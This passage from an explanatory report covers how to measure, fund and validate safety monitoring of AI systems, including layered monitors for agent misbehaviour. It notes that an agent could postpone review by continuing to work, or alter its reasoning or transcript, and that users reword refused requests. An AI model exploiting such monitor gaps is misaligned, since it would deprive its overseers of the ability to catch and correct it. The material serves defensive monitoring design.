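*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, gives a medical example that is nearly as fragile. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test in East Africa, 12 (5.3 percent) tested positive. A separate study had checked the same kind of test against a more accurate one and found a recall of 94.1 percent and a specificity of 96.9 percent. Correcting for the test's errors gives an estimated HIV prevalence of 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

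About four-fifths of the variance behind that standard error comes from the specificity estimate, because the separate study included only 32 women without HIV. One of them tested positive. The corrected estimate would have been 5.7 percent if none had tested positive, and below zero if two had.

The company has far more data than that, but it also needs a much more precise estimate. To estimate the number of attempts to within 50, it would have to know its false-positive rate to within about 0.0005 percentage points. That would take around 170 million conversations that it knew to be harmless, or 17 months of traffic. Even then, chance alone would make the number of false flags vary by about 100 from month to month, so a month in which attempts doubled could look ordinary.

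Edwards and colleagues also require recall and specificity to carry over from the validation data to the population of interest, a condition that may be harder to meet. Recall measured on planted tests may not carry over if the planted requests don't resemble real ones.

The correction works much better for common harms. If 1 percent of conversations involved fraud, the same mistake about specificity would change the estimate from 1.00 to 1.01 percent.

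For rare harms, the company gets a better estimate by having reviewers read the flagged conversations. If they correctly confirm 95 as harmful and recall is 95 percent, the estimated number of attempts is 95/0.95 = 100. This estimate does not depend on specificity, and an error in recall changes it only moderately. If recall were really 75 percent, the number of attempts would be 127. But the reviewers have to be very accurate, because wrongly confirming 1 percent of the harmless flags would double the estimate.

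### How many planted tests are enough

Planted tests don't depend on how often real dangerous requests occur, because the company sends the test requests itself. It still has to decide how many to send and how many misses should raise an alarm.

Suppose the screen's recall on these tests is normally 95 percent. The company wants to know if it falls to 90 percent, the lowest level its first claim allows. That fall may look small, but it would double the number of real attempts that get through, from 5 a month to 10. If each test succeeds or fails independently, the binomial distribution gives the chance of an alarm:

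| Tests a month | Misses that raise an alarm | Chance of a false alarm (recall still 95%) | Chance of an alarm if recall is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 3.8% | 38.4% |
| 100 | 10 | 2.8% | 54.9% |
| 200 | 17 | 2.4% | 79.3% |
| 400 | 29 | 3.1% | 97.7% |

With 50 tests, the company would probably overlook the fall in any given month, and the chance of overlooking it three months running is nearly one in four. Lowering the alarm level from six misses to five would raise the chance of catching the fall to 57 percent, but the company would then get a false alarm in 10 percent of normal months. It can improve both figures only by running more tests.

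A standard approximation gives the number required. For a 3 percent chance of a false alarm and a 3 percent chance of overlooking the fall, it is

n ≈ [1.88 × (√(0.05 × 0.95) + √(0.10 × 0.90)) / (0.10 − 0.05)]² ≈ 380

The 1.88 corresponds to the 3 percent, and the rest compares the random variation in the results with the size of the fall. Smaller falls take many more tests to detect. The company would need about 1,300 tests a month to notice a fall from 95 to 92.5 percent equally reliably.

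Large failures can be detected with very few tests. If an engineer forgets to connect a route to the screen, every test on that route fails. A screen with 95 percent recall would miss three out of three tests by chance only about once in 8,000 times.

This matters because the company's claim applies to every product route. If it divides 400 tests evenly among ten routes, each route gets 40. If the alarm sounds at seven misses on any route, the overall chance of a false alarm stays at about 3 percent, and a bypassed route is certain to trigger the alarm. But if recall on a single route falls to 90 percent, the alarm sounds only about one month in ten. The company can use the overall total to detect gradual decline and each route's results to detect a bypass, though both may fail to detect a gradual decline on one route.

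All these figures assume that the tests are independent, but real tests often aren't. Engineers might write 40 requests and then write ten versions of each to get 400 tests. If the screen catches either all ten versions of a request or none, the company effectively has only 40 tests. Missing three requests then produces 30 misses, so the chance of a false alarm rises from 3 percent to about 32 percent. The company should therefore count distinct requests when it decides whether it has enough tests.

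### What an alarm means and who must act on it

Suppose the company checks three independent indicators every month, and each check has a 3 percent chance of a false alarm. It should expect 3 × 12 × 0.03 ≈ 1.1 false alarms a year. A management team can tolerate that many, as long as it remembers that some alarms are false.

How many are false depends on a base rate, just as it does for flags. If there is a 2 percent chance that recall has fallen to 90 percent in a given month, an alarm from 400 tests is right about 39 percent of the time:

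(0.02 × 0.977) / (0.02 × 0.977 + 0.98 × 0.031) ≈ 0.39

The first response to an alarm should therefore be quick and take little effort. If the company immediately sends 400 new tests and these also raise the alarm, the probability that recall has really fallen rises to about 95 percent. The company doesn't need a second batch for a route on which every test has failed.

The management team should set the alarm level, for the reasons HSE gives about tolerances, and should set it before the results come in. HSE also recommends making one person responsible for gathering the data, reporting to management and raising the alarm. At the invented company, that person should not belong to the team that built the screen.

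HSE sees little point in collecting the data unless someone follows up whenever an indicator goes outside its tolerance. The company could name an engineer who must run the second batch the same day and may undo the latest update to the screen without asking permission. Without that authority, people may discuss a correct alarm but not act on it.

The alarm level may turn out to be too strict or too lenient, and HSE advises companies to review it. A review is awkward just after an alarm, because raising the level is the easiest way to clear it. The company should write down its reasons for any change and apply the new level only to later months.

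### Fifteen years of injury rates

Many organisations set no alarm level and simply react to the latest figure. Much of what they react to can be chance variation, as it can with the recordable injury rate, which reassured BP's managers before the Texas City explosion.

Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, studied this rate, formally called the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), at ten companies, mostly in construction and energy. Companies calculate TRIR per 200,000 hours of work. Each of the ten supplied 15 years of monthly figures for injuries, deaths and hours worked.

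For each company, the researchers built a statistical model from past injury rates and tested how well it predicted later ones. They concluded that 96 to 98 percent of the variation in the rate was random. They needed at least 100 months of data to make reasonable predictions, and most companies change their managers' approach, their safety programmes or even their business in that time.

The uncertainty in a single year's injury rate is large. Hallowell and colleagues imagine a company with 7 injuries in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4 per 200,000 hours, and another with 24 injuries in 6 million hours, a rate of 0.8. The difference could easily be due to chance, because the 95 percent range for the underlying rate runs from 0.69 to 2.95 for the first company and from 0.54 to 1.19 for the second. A client choosing between them would probably still think the second much safer. To report a rate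 of 1.0 accurately to one decimal place, a company would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 full-time employees for a year.

At least one number in the study must be wrong. It reports a total of 3.26 trillion hours, which would mean the ten companies together had about 109 million full-time workers in each of the 15 years. The same total appears in the peer-reviewed version in *Professional Safety* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021). The calculations about ranges don't depend on this figure, but it raises doubts about how carefully anyone checked the data.

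The study's finding that 96 to 98 percent of the variation in injury rates is random means that most short-term changes in a company's rate are noise. That is enough reason not to base bonuses on last year's figure. But if a company's safety never changed, all the variation in its rate would be random, and the rate could still be a fair measure of its average safety.

Hallowell and colleagues also found no association between injury rates and deaths. This fits what happened at Texas City, but deaths are so much rarer than injuries that a study can easily miss a real connection between the two. The result is therefore weaker evidence than the paper's firm wording suggests.

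A construction company can't get more data about injuries without employing more people or waiting longer. Hallowell and colleagues therefore call for measures that frequently assess the safety system itself. Planted tests are one such measure, because a company can run 400 in a month if 50 are too few.

### Building confidence from a run without breaches

Even with enough tests each month, the managers need a way to combine results across months. A year of good results should give them more confidence than one good month, and a breach should reduce that confidence quickly.

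Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose a method for this. Subjective logic is a way of calculating with uncertain beliefs. It divides one unit among belief that a claim is true, disbelief, and uncertainty. After r results for the claim and s against it, the usual division is

- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
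- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With no results at all, everything is uncertainty. After 10 good results, belief is 0.83, and after 100 it is 0.98.

Herd and Heinemann apply this to software that detects traffic cones for a self-driving car. They group the camera images into windows of ten. An image counts against the claim if the software misses at least half the nearby cones. After each window, the method adds the new results to the old ones. If the window contains any violations, it also moves some belief to disbelief, in proportion to how bad the window was.

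The extra penalty makes a large difference. Suppose ten windows have passed without a violation, so belief is 0.98, and the next window has two violations in its ten images. Adding the results would lower belief to 108/112, or 0.96. If the penalty also removes a share of belief equal to the window's disbelief, which is 2/12, belief falls to 0.80. Returning to 0.98 would then take about 100 windows without a violation.

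Herd and Heinemann chose this asymmetry deliberately. They regard a period without violations as weak evidence that builds up slowly, and a violation as a signal that needs a prompt response. When they tested the method in a driving simulator, belief in the claim dropped after violations appeared and then recovered slowly.

The penalty is a design choice and doesn't follow from the laws of probability, so a belief of 0.80 doesn't mean the claim has an 80 percent chance of being true. Managers can still use the score to decide when to act, as long as they agree on a threshold beforehand. A false alarm can also lower the score too much, so Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only if the drop lasts for a set period. If the company checks an indicator once a month, running a second batch of tests on the same day would be faster than waiting to see whether the drop lasts.

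The simulator's software also had the location of every cone, so it could count the ones the detector missed. A real road wouldn't provide that information, so the invented company should use the method only for its planted tests.

The growth in confidence depends on the assumption that the windows are independent and don't overlap. Images taken moments apart usually show the same cones in the same light, so ten clean windows in a row may contain little more information than one. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge the problem and leave it to future work.

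The company would break the same assumption if it sent the same 400 requests every month. After a year it would have 4,800 results and would calculate an uncertainty of 0.04 percent. But if the screen hadn't changed, the last eleven months would mostly have repeated the first, so the uncertainty should still be near 0.5 percent. The company would need to write new requests to justify more confidence.

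If the screen has changed, the old results are partly out of date. Herd and Heinemann suggest letting uncertainty grow again when no new evidence arrives. The company could do the same after each update, for example by counting each earlier result as half a result. But after 4,800 good results, belief would still be above 0.99, so starting again from zero would be safer after a major update.

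## What monitoring costs and how to divide a budget

The hypothetical company now wants 400 new planted tests a month, people to read 10,000 flags, and a team of outside testers. Its budget is limited, so it needs to know the cost and benefit of each check.

Monitoring costs money for things such as computing and salaries. It can also leave users worse off, for example when a filter refuses a harmless request or a stranger reads their conversation.

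### Computing

Every check by a language model takes computing power beyond what the main model needs to answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic by Sharma and colleagues, tested classifiers, programs that sort text into harmful and harmless. One classifier read users' requests and another read the model's answers. Together they added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model.

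A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared that design with three newer ones:

| System | Computing relative to the older system | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads each answer together with the request | 150% | 0.038% |
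| A small classifier on everything and a larger one on whatever it flags | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A probe on everything and a larger classifier on whatever it flags | 3.5% | 0.050% |

In the third system, a small classifier read all the traffic, and only about 10 percent reached a larger classifier that cost roughly three times as much to run. The small classifier therefore accounted for 77 percent of the total cost. The fourth system replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple detector that uses numbers the main model already computes while writing its answer. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger classifier.

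Checking in stages produced only part of the savings. The third system costs 5.4 times less than the second, but a newer, more efficient classifier accounts for a factor of three by itself.

The 3.5 percent is a share of what the older classifiers cost, not of what the main model costs. If the older system added 23.7 percent to the main model's cost, as in the 2025 paper, the newest one adds about 0.8 percent (0.035 × 23.7). This is a rough estimate because the classifiers in the two papers protected different models.

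Monitoring agents takes far more compute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20 percent of the compute that the monitored models use when they run, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* cites a spokesperson who said the figure reflects internal research, so it is weak evidence of how much compute monitoring ordinary users would take. Checking an agent's work probably takes more compute because the monitor may have to follow a long series of actions, whereas Anthropic's classifiers judge one exchange at a time.

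Investigating a serious alarm costs extra. Outside experts told Fortune (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026) that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face incident. That estimate excludes the time of the people involved. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and acknowledges that its safety requirements slow its releases.

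### Costs to users and staff

**Wrongly refused requests.** The 2025 classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. The newest system would have refused 0.05 percent of real traffic in December 2025, when Anthropic ran it alongside the live service. At these rates, the invented company's 10 million monthly conversations would include 38,000 refusals with the 2025 classifiers and 5,000 with the newest system.

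Not all of that improvement came from the new design. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the older kind of system themselves, it refused only 0.073 percent of traffic, so where developers set a classifier's threshold can evidently matter as much as how they build it. The newest system also refuses slightly more traffic than the two designs before it, so some of the saving in computing came from accepting more refusals.

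**Delay.** A check that must finish before the user sees an answer adds waiting time. If checks added 0.2 seconds to each conversation, the company's users would wait about 556 extra hours a month in total, though few would notice. A ten-second check on every conversation would drive people away. Developers can avoid most of the delay by checking an answer while the model writes it or by reviewing the record afterwards, but a later review can't stop the user from reading the answer.

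**Human reviewers.** If a reviewer costs $50 an hour and spends six minutes on each case, each case costs $5. At that invented pace, reviewing the company's 10,095 flags would take about 1,010 hours, which is full-time work for six or seven people.

About 10,000 of those flags each month are harmless, so reading them all exposes that many innocent conversations to reviewers. This loss of privacy doesn't appear in the accounts, but a developer that takes it seriously will accept less coverage to limit it. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's monitoring of outside customers doesn't routinely send cases to the company's own reviewers. According to Diario TI, OpenAI also honours agreements not to retain some customers' data, which can leave the monitor with less context.

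Operators limit alarms because each false one takes up staff attention. Diario TI reports that at OpenAI, only alerts about training the most advanced models can page staff at any hour. Alerts about other work reach staff during working hours, and the company has switched off paging for internal use of Codex, its coding agent.

In OpenAI's replay test, the new monitors raised an alert more than 30 hours before the breach at Hugging Face, but rationing when alerts can page people makes that early warning less useful. The original incident began in evaluations, where, according to this description, alerts can page people only during working hours. An alert at six on a Friday evening could therefore wait 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes, which would largely solve the problem.

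### How OpenAI layers its checks

Operators can cut most of these costs by using cheap checks on everything and expensive ones on the few cases that look suspicious. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published systems that start with probes and pass suspicious cases to a language model, as *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, points out. Those two systems look for users with harmful aims. OpenAI uses a longer sequence to look for misbehaviour by the models themselves, and it described the layers in October 2026:

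- Layer 0 consists of probes that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, at the price of many false alarms.
- In layer 1, a language model reads the agent's recent conversation, its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before acting) and its use of tools. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test.
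- In layer 2, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the agent's full history and run code in an isolated environment. One kind of investigator looks for security incidents that need a response, and another for behaviour that deserves research.
- In layer 3, which covers only sensitive work, an automated investigator compares the agent's record with network logs, other system data and past incidents. It then decides whether to alert a person.

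Urgent alerts usually reach OpenAI's staff within 15 minutes where paging is on, and some critical ones pause the work automatically.

Layer 3's comparison with other logs matters because the earlier layers rely mostly on the agent's own record. If an agent leaves something out of its reasoning or alters its transcript, the network log may still show that it contacted an outside server.

In this arrangement, the later layers cannot catch misbehaviour that the first one misses. If the probes catch 70 percent of misbehaviour, the whole system can catch at most 70 percent. OpenAI therefore also sends layer 1 a random 5 percent of the activity that the probes did not flag. According to Diario TI, it does this because it is still working out whether its probes detect unknown kinds of misalignment.

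A random sample suits that purpose because the choice doesn't depend on what the probes flag or what the engineers find suspicious. It can also be used to estimate how many cases the probes missed in total. If layer 1 finds three real cases in the 5 percent sample, the probes probably missed about 60, although with only three cases the true number could easily be 20 or 150. The estimate leaves out any case that layer 1 fails to recognise. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI could not yet confidently measure how much its monitoring misses on open-ended real traffic.

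Training runs of the most advanced models and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to layer 1. NDTV Profit attributes this to "the sensitivity of the probes" without explaining further. This most likely means that the probes would flag so much of this work that they would hardly reduce the load on layer 1.

The costs would support that decision. Suppose a first check costs $0.0001 per case and a second costs $0.01. If the first check flags 5 percent of cases, and the second runs on those plus a random 5 percent of the rest, the total cost is about 89 percent lower than running the second check on every case. If the first check flags 90 percent, the saving is only about 8 percent, which is too little to justify accepting the cases it misses in the riskiest work.

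Operators also have to decide how often to check. OpenAI's layer 1 used to run on Codex traffic only when the agent handed control back to the user. METR and Redwood Research found that an agent could postpone its review indefinitely by continuing to work. They also found that about 10 percent of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July, because the monitor didn't check when an agent condensed its earlier work to save space. OpenAI now checks at those points too and is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes. More frequent checks use more computing, but they limit how long an agent can misbehave before a review.

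A cheaper reviewing model may miss more. OpenAI found that monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more than those built on two related models, Terra and Luna, though it acknowledges that part of the difference arose because it had tuned the instructions for Sol. Without the detection rates, outsiders can't tell how much detection an operator would lose by choosing another model.

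### Layered review at the invented company

The invented company can use the same approach. Its screen costs $0.0001 per conversation, a reviewing model $0.01 and a person $5. Running the reviewing model on all 10 million conversations would cost $100,000 a month. Having people read every flag would cost about $50,500, plus $1,000 for the screen.

In a layered arrangement, the reviewing model reads the flags and a random 5 percent of the remaining conversations, and people read the tenth of the flags that the reviewing model finds most worrying:

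| Layer | Conversations a month | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Screen on everything | 10,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Reviewing model on flags | 10,095 | $101 |
| Reviewing model on a random 5% of the rest | 499,495 | $4,995 |
| People on a tenth of the flags | 1,010 | $5,048 |
| Total | | about $11,100 |

Having a model review the flags first saves about $40,000 a month compared with having people read every flag, and reviewers see about 9,000 fewer innocent conversations. But the model will sometimes dismiss a dangerous conversation. If it passes on only 90 percent of the 95 harmful flags, the company will miss nine or ten more attempts a month, raising the total from 5 to 14 or 15. Before adopting this arrangement, the company should send planted tests through the whole sequence and measure how many reach a person.

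The random sample takes nearly half the budget and finds very little in a normal month. The screen misses 5 attempts a month, so a 5 percent sample is expected to contain 0.25 of them. Even if the reviewing model recognises every missed attempt in the sample, it will find one every four months on average, at a cost of $20,000 each.

The sample is more useful as an alarm for large failures. Suppose a new kind of dangerous request becomes popular and the screen misses all 40 attempts in a month. The sample would then contain at least one of them 87 percent of the time:

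1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

Planted tests can't detect this failure until someone thinks of the new kind of request, and the outside testers' next visit may be months away. The sample seems worth $5,000 a month if the company thinks new kinds of request are a serious danger, but if it mainly wants to catch individual attackers, it should spend the money elsewhere.

The total also holds only if hardly anything from the random sample reaches a person. If the reviewing model wrongly sends people one harmless conversation in a thousand, they read 500 more cases, which costs $2,500. At one in a hundred, they read about 5,000 more, and the monthly bill more than triples. The reviewing model's false-positive rate can therefore affect the budget more than the model's price does.

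### What a reading is worth

The layered example shows what checks cost but not how much the company should be willing to pay for them. Decision theorists work this out using the value of information, which is how much a piece of information reduces the expected loss if people act on it sensibly. An indicator, however accurate, is worth paying for only if some possible reading would change a decision.

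Suppose there is a 10 percent chance in a given month that a safety measure has failed. If it has failed and nobody acts, the loss is $1 million. The company can intervene for $200,000, which prevents the entire loss. These figures are invented.

Without an indicator, the company does better to do nothing, because doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.10 × $1,000,000 = $100,000, while intervening every month costs $200,000.

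Now add an indicator that raises an alarm in 80 percent of the months when the measure has failed and in 5 percent of the months when it hasn't. The company intervenes only after an alarm:

- The chance of an alarm is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.125, so interventions cost $25,000 a month on average.
- The chance of a failure without an alarm is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, so missed failures cost $20,000.

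The indicator cuts the expected cost from $100,000 to $45,000 a month, saving $55,000. A perfect indicator would save $80,000 a month, so the company should not pay more than that to monitor this failure.

If the indicator's recall decays to 20 percent, perhaps because attackers have learned to avoid it, interventions cost $13,000 and missed failures cost $80,000, so the saving shrinks to $7,000. An indicator that costs $10,000 a month was well worth its price before but now loses money, though its monthly reports may look the same. The company has to keep measuring the indicator's recall to notice the change.

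For any recall r and false-alarm rate f, the monthly saving in this example is

$80,000 × r − $180,000 × f

as long as the result is positive. The first term is the benefit of catching real failures and the second is the cost of responding to false alarms. With 5 percent false alarms, the saving reaches zero when recall is about 11 percent. Below that, even after an alarm the chance of a real failure is less than 20 percent, and spending $200,000 to avert a possible $1 million loss is no longer worthwhile. The company should then ignore the alarm, which makes the indicator worthless.

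Even a good indicator can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. If an indicator catches 80 percent of failures, has a 5 percent false alarm rate, and the chance of failure is 1 percent, only about 14 percent of its alarms are correct. It isn't worth spending $200,000 in response to such an alarm unless a second batch of tests confirms it.

The formula can also help the company decide how many planted tests to buy. The previous section gave the chances of a true and a false alarm for four numbers of tests, where the failure was a fall in the screen's recall from 95 to 90 percent. If that failure has the probability and costs in this example, and each new test costs an invented $100 to write and send, the results are:

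| Tests a month | Monthly saving before the cost of tests | Cost of tests | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $23,900 | $5,000 | $18,900 |
| 100 | $38,900 | $10,000 | $28,900 |
| 200 | $59,100 | $20,000 | $39,100 |
| 400 | $72,600 | $40,000 | $32,600 |

On these figures, the company should send 200 tests rather than 400. The extra 200 would make detecting the fall much more reliable, but each would save about $67 and cost $100. If tests cost $50 each, 400 would be the better choice. The company can compare all its checks this way and move money from those where the last dollar saves little to those where it saves more.

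### When nobody can price the loss

All of this depends on the $1 million loss figure. A company can use past cases to estimate the loss from fraud or a leak of customer data, but not from an engineered pandemic.

Suppose that running the reviewing model on every conversation, for $100,000 a month, would lower the monthly chance of a catastrophe by one in a million. The expense is justified if the catastrophe would cost more than $100 billion. Someone who puts the cost at $10 billion will reject the proposal, while someone who puts it at $10 trillion will consider it a bargain. The one-in-a-million figure is also a guess, and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. A manager can therefore choose estimates that justify the budget already set.

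The company's own interests make this worse, because if it is worth $1 billion, it can't lose more than that, however many people die. To its owners, the same reduction in risk is worth only $1,000 a month. A company that accurately calculated only its own losses would therefore spend far too little on protecting everyone else.

One response is to fix a minimum level of monitoring for the worst harms and leave it out of the calculation. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, OpenAI has since August 2026 required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. For the more capable Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. The requirement depends on a model's capabilities, so nobody has to estimate the loss first. The risk framework by Campos and colleagues similarly sets the tolerable risk in advance and requires development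 to stop if the safeguards fall short. Such rules are harder to argue against when money is tight, and an outsider can check whether a company has followed them.

One argument against a fixed minimum is that someone still has to choose it. Reviewing 5 percent of unflagged activity instead of 1 or 20 percent involves a judgement, even if unwritten, about what a missed case is worth. A badly chosen minimum can also waste money that would have bought more safety elsewhere. If a rule obliged the invented company to have people read 10,000 random unflagged conversations a month, it would spend $50,000 and expect to find a miss about once in 17 years. Managers may also treat the minimum as all they have to do.

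That last example suggests that a minimum should specify what the monitoring must be able to detect, rather than how much monitoring the company must do. The invented company's claim that the screen catches at least 90 percent of known kinds of dangerous request on every product route would be a suitable minimum. The company could treat the tests needed to check that claim as a fixed expense, then use value-of-information calculations to find the cheapest way to run them and to divide the remaining money. For fraud and other harms whose financial cost is reasonably well known, it could use these calculations from the start.

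## How indicators lose validity when people and models adapt

The invented company chose, tested and funded its indicators based on how staff, users and the model behaved before anyone acted on the results. That behaviour starts to change once managers pay bonuses for a high block rate, the screen refuses somebody's request, or engineers train a model to score well. Adaptation is a change in the behaviour of staff, users or a model caused by the indicator or by what people do with it. Because of adaptation, an indicator that does well in every test in its first year can mean very little by its third.

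The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, quotes his original wording, that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people now know Goodhart's law in a shorter form, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Campbell's law, a similar principle from the social sciences, adds that the pressure corrupts the activity being measured.

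### Four ways for an indicator to come apart from safety

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The regressional mechanism can occur without any bad behaviour.

Regressional Goodhart happens when someone picks the best-looking option and the indicator is partly noise. Suppose the company's engineers build 20 versions of the screen and release the one with the highest score. Each score is the version's true safety plus independent noise that varies just as much. Let one unit be the standard deviation of true safety, which describes how widely the versions differ. If safety and noise both follow a normal distribution, the scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard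 deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is on average

1.87 × 1.41 ≈ 2.64

units above the average version. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of this is real. If the noise averages zero, it is

expected safety = average + (score − average) × Var(safety) / (Var(safety) + Var(noise))

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so the winner is on average only 1.32 units safer than the average version.

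The company was still right to pick this version, because one chosen at random would have been average. But it would be wrong to believe that the version is 2.64 units better than average, since even a perfect indicator would have found one only 1.87 units better. To see the effect in percentages, suppose the 20 versions have an average recall of 90 percent and the engineers run 200 planted tests on each. Chance alone then gives the block rates a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points. If the versions' true recall varies by the same amount, the winner will show a block rate of nearly 96 percent but have a recall of about 93 percent.

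Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect is unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest of the four to overcome. Both are right, because the gap always appears but its size is predictable. The company can use the formula to lower the winning score, or retest the winner on a fresh batch of tests, whose noise did not affect the choice.

Extremal Goodhart happens when someone pushes an indicator beyond the range in which it was known to track the goal. When the company's block rate was between 85 and 95 percent, a higher rate meant that reviewers stopped more attackers. The engineers then aim for 99.9 percent by making the screen flag nearly anything that mentions a pathogen. If this raises the false-positive rate from 0.1 to 1 percent, the reviewers get about 100,000 flags a month instead of 10,000. At six minutes each, those would take 10,000 hours to review, about ten times what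 the company has staff for. The block rate is then the highest it has been, but dangerous conversations wait for review behind harmless ones.

Sometimes the true relationship was curved all along, but the early data covered too little of the curve to show it. In other cases the relationship changes beyond a certain point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

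Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes an indicator directly without changing what made it informative. Suppose the company's records show that reviewers who decide quickly also decide well. This is because experience makes people both faster and more accurate. A manager who sees only the correlation sets a limit of three minutes per case. Reviewers get faster without becoming more experienced, and their decisions probably get worse. The heart drugs that suppressed extra beats without saving lives are an example of the same mistake.

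Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goal. An attacker can look for the kinds of request on which the planted tests are a poor guide to the screen's performance, so that the company's good results work in the attacker's favour. The company can also create opponents through the incentives it sets. Manheim and Garrabrant recount, but doubt, a story that a reward for dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. Similarly, if the company pays test writers for every planted test that the screen blocks, they will soon write many tests that are easy to block.

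The four often occur together. Regressional Goodhart alone leaves the company with a smaller improvement than it thinks it has, but the other three can make things worse while the indicator improves.

### Ambulances and the eight-minute mark

English ambulance services are a well-documented case of organisations adapting to a target, partly because inspectors had the time of every call. The target, set in 1996, was to reach 75 percent of category A calls, those that may be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. For years, missing it had few consequences. In 1999–2000, some ambulance trusts, the public bodies that run the service, reached only 40 percent of these calls in time.

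From 2002 the target counted towards each trust's annual "star rating". The government publicly named trusts with no stars as failing, and their chief executives could lose their jobs. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that 3 of 32 trusts met the target in 2000–01 and 26 of 31 in 2004–05. Wales had the same target without the public shaming, and its service continued to reach fewer than 60 percent of calls within the target time.

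Some of the reported English improvement came from altered records. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the inspectorate, found that one service had "corrected" response times from just over eight minutes to just under. It then reanalysed the data from every service and found signs of the same practice in about a third of them.

The inspectors looked at how many responses took each length of time. The number should fall gradually as times get longer, with no sudden change at eight minutes, but some trusts had a spike at eight minutes and a shortage straight after it. Where the break was clear, the inspectors fitted a line to the number of responses between 7:01 and 8:00, extended it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00, and compared the prediction with the recorded number. In most of the cases they judged significant, the recorded number fell outside the range where it should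 have landed 95 percent of the time.

One service's recorded times had spikes at every whole minute because staff had entered many by hand and rounded them. An analyst who looked only at the eight-minute mark could have mistaken this poor record-keeping for cheating.

Bevan and Hamblin report the inspectors' estimate that even the most dramatic corrections improved a trust's result by at most 6 percent, while performance had improved by up to 20 percent. Most of the gain therefore seems real. That estimate covers only altered times, though, and trusts had other ways to improve the figure:

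- They decided locally which calls belonged in category A. Bevan and Hood (2006), in the journal *Public Administration*, report that the share ranged from under 10 percent of emergency calls to over 50 percent.
- Some allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where crews could reach more people within eight minutes.
- The first vehicle to arrive stopped the clock. According to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, this could be a motorbike, and one in four patients who needed hospital treatment then had a further, hidden wait for something that could carry them.

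The choice of category can change a trust's result substantially. Suppose a trust has 400 category A calls and reaches 260 of them in time, which is 65 percent. If it moves 54 of the late calls to a lower category, its result becomes 260 out of 346, or 75 percent, though no ambulance has arrived sooner. Staff at many trusts alleged that colleagues did something like this, but the inspectors found hard evidence only once.

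Bevan and Hood conclude that when an organisation reports meeting a target, there are four possibilities. All may be well, or the organisation may have neglected whatever nobody measures, met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or missed it and altered the data. A government that doesn't know how many of its managers are honest can't tell from the reported figure which of these happened. Bevan and Hood also expect fewer managers to be honest over time, as honest ones learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage.

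The invented company also has a target, which requires reviewers to act on every flag within 24 hours. Suppose 60 decisions a month come in the last hour before the deadline and 4 in the hour after it. This pattern resembles the ambulance data, but it is weaker evidence of tampering. An ambulance crew can hardly time its arrival to the second, whereas reviewers can see a deadline coming and may simply have hurried, as the company wanted. To tell whether they hurried or just clicked "harmless", the company would have to check the quality of those 60 decisions, which the time stamps don't record.

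### Users who change their requests

Users adapt without seeing any indicator. They see a refusal, and some of them try again in other words.

Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification. In the basic model, an operator uses a rule to sort people, who learn something about the rule and change the features it uses if a better result is worth the effort or expense. If a bank lends to people with low debts, some applicants will pay off their debts, which makes them safer borrowers, and others will move their debts to where the bank doesn't look. The bank tested its rule on applicants who had no reason to do either, so the rule will probably do worse on the next year's applicants than in the test. The bank can make the rule stricter to compensate, but that makes it harder for honest applicants who change nothing to get a loan.

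At the invented company, suppose that 100 people make dangerous requests every month, and that the screen still catches 98 percent of plainly worded requests and 60 percent of disguised ones. In January, 80 percent of the requests are plain, and the screen's recall is

0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.60 ≈ 0.90

By June, people who met a refusal have changed their wording, and only 30 percent are plain:

0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.60 ≈ 0.71

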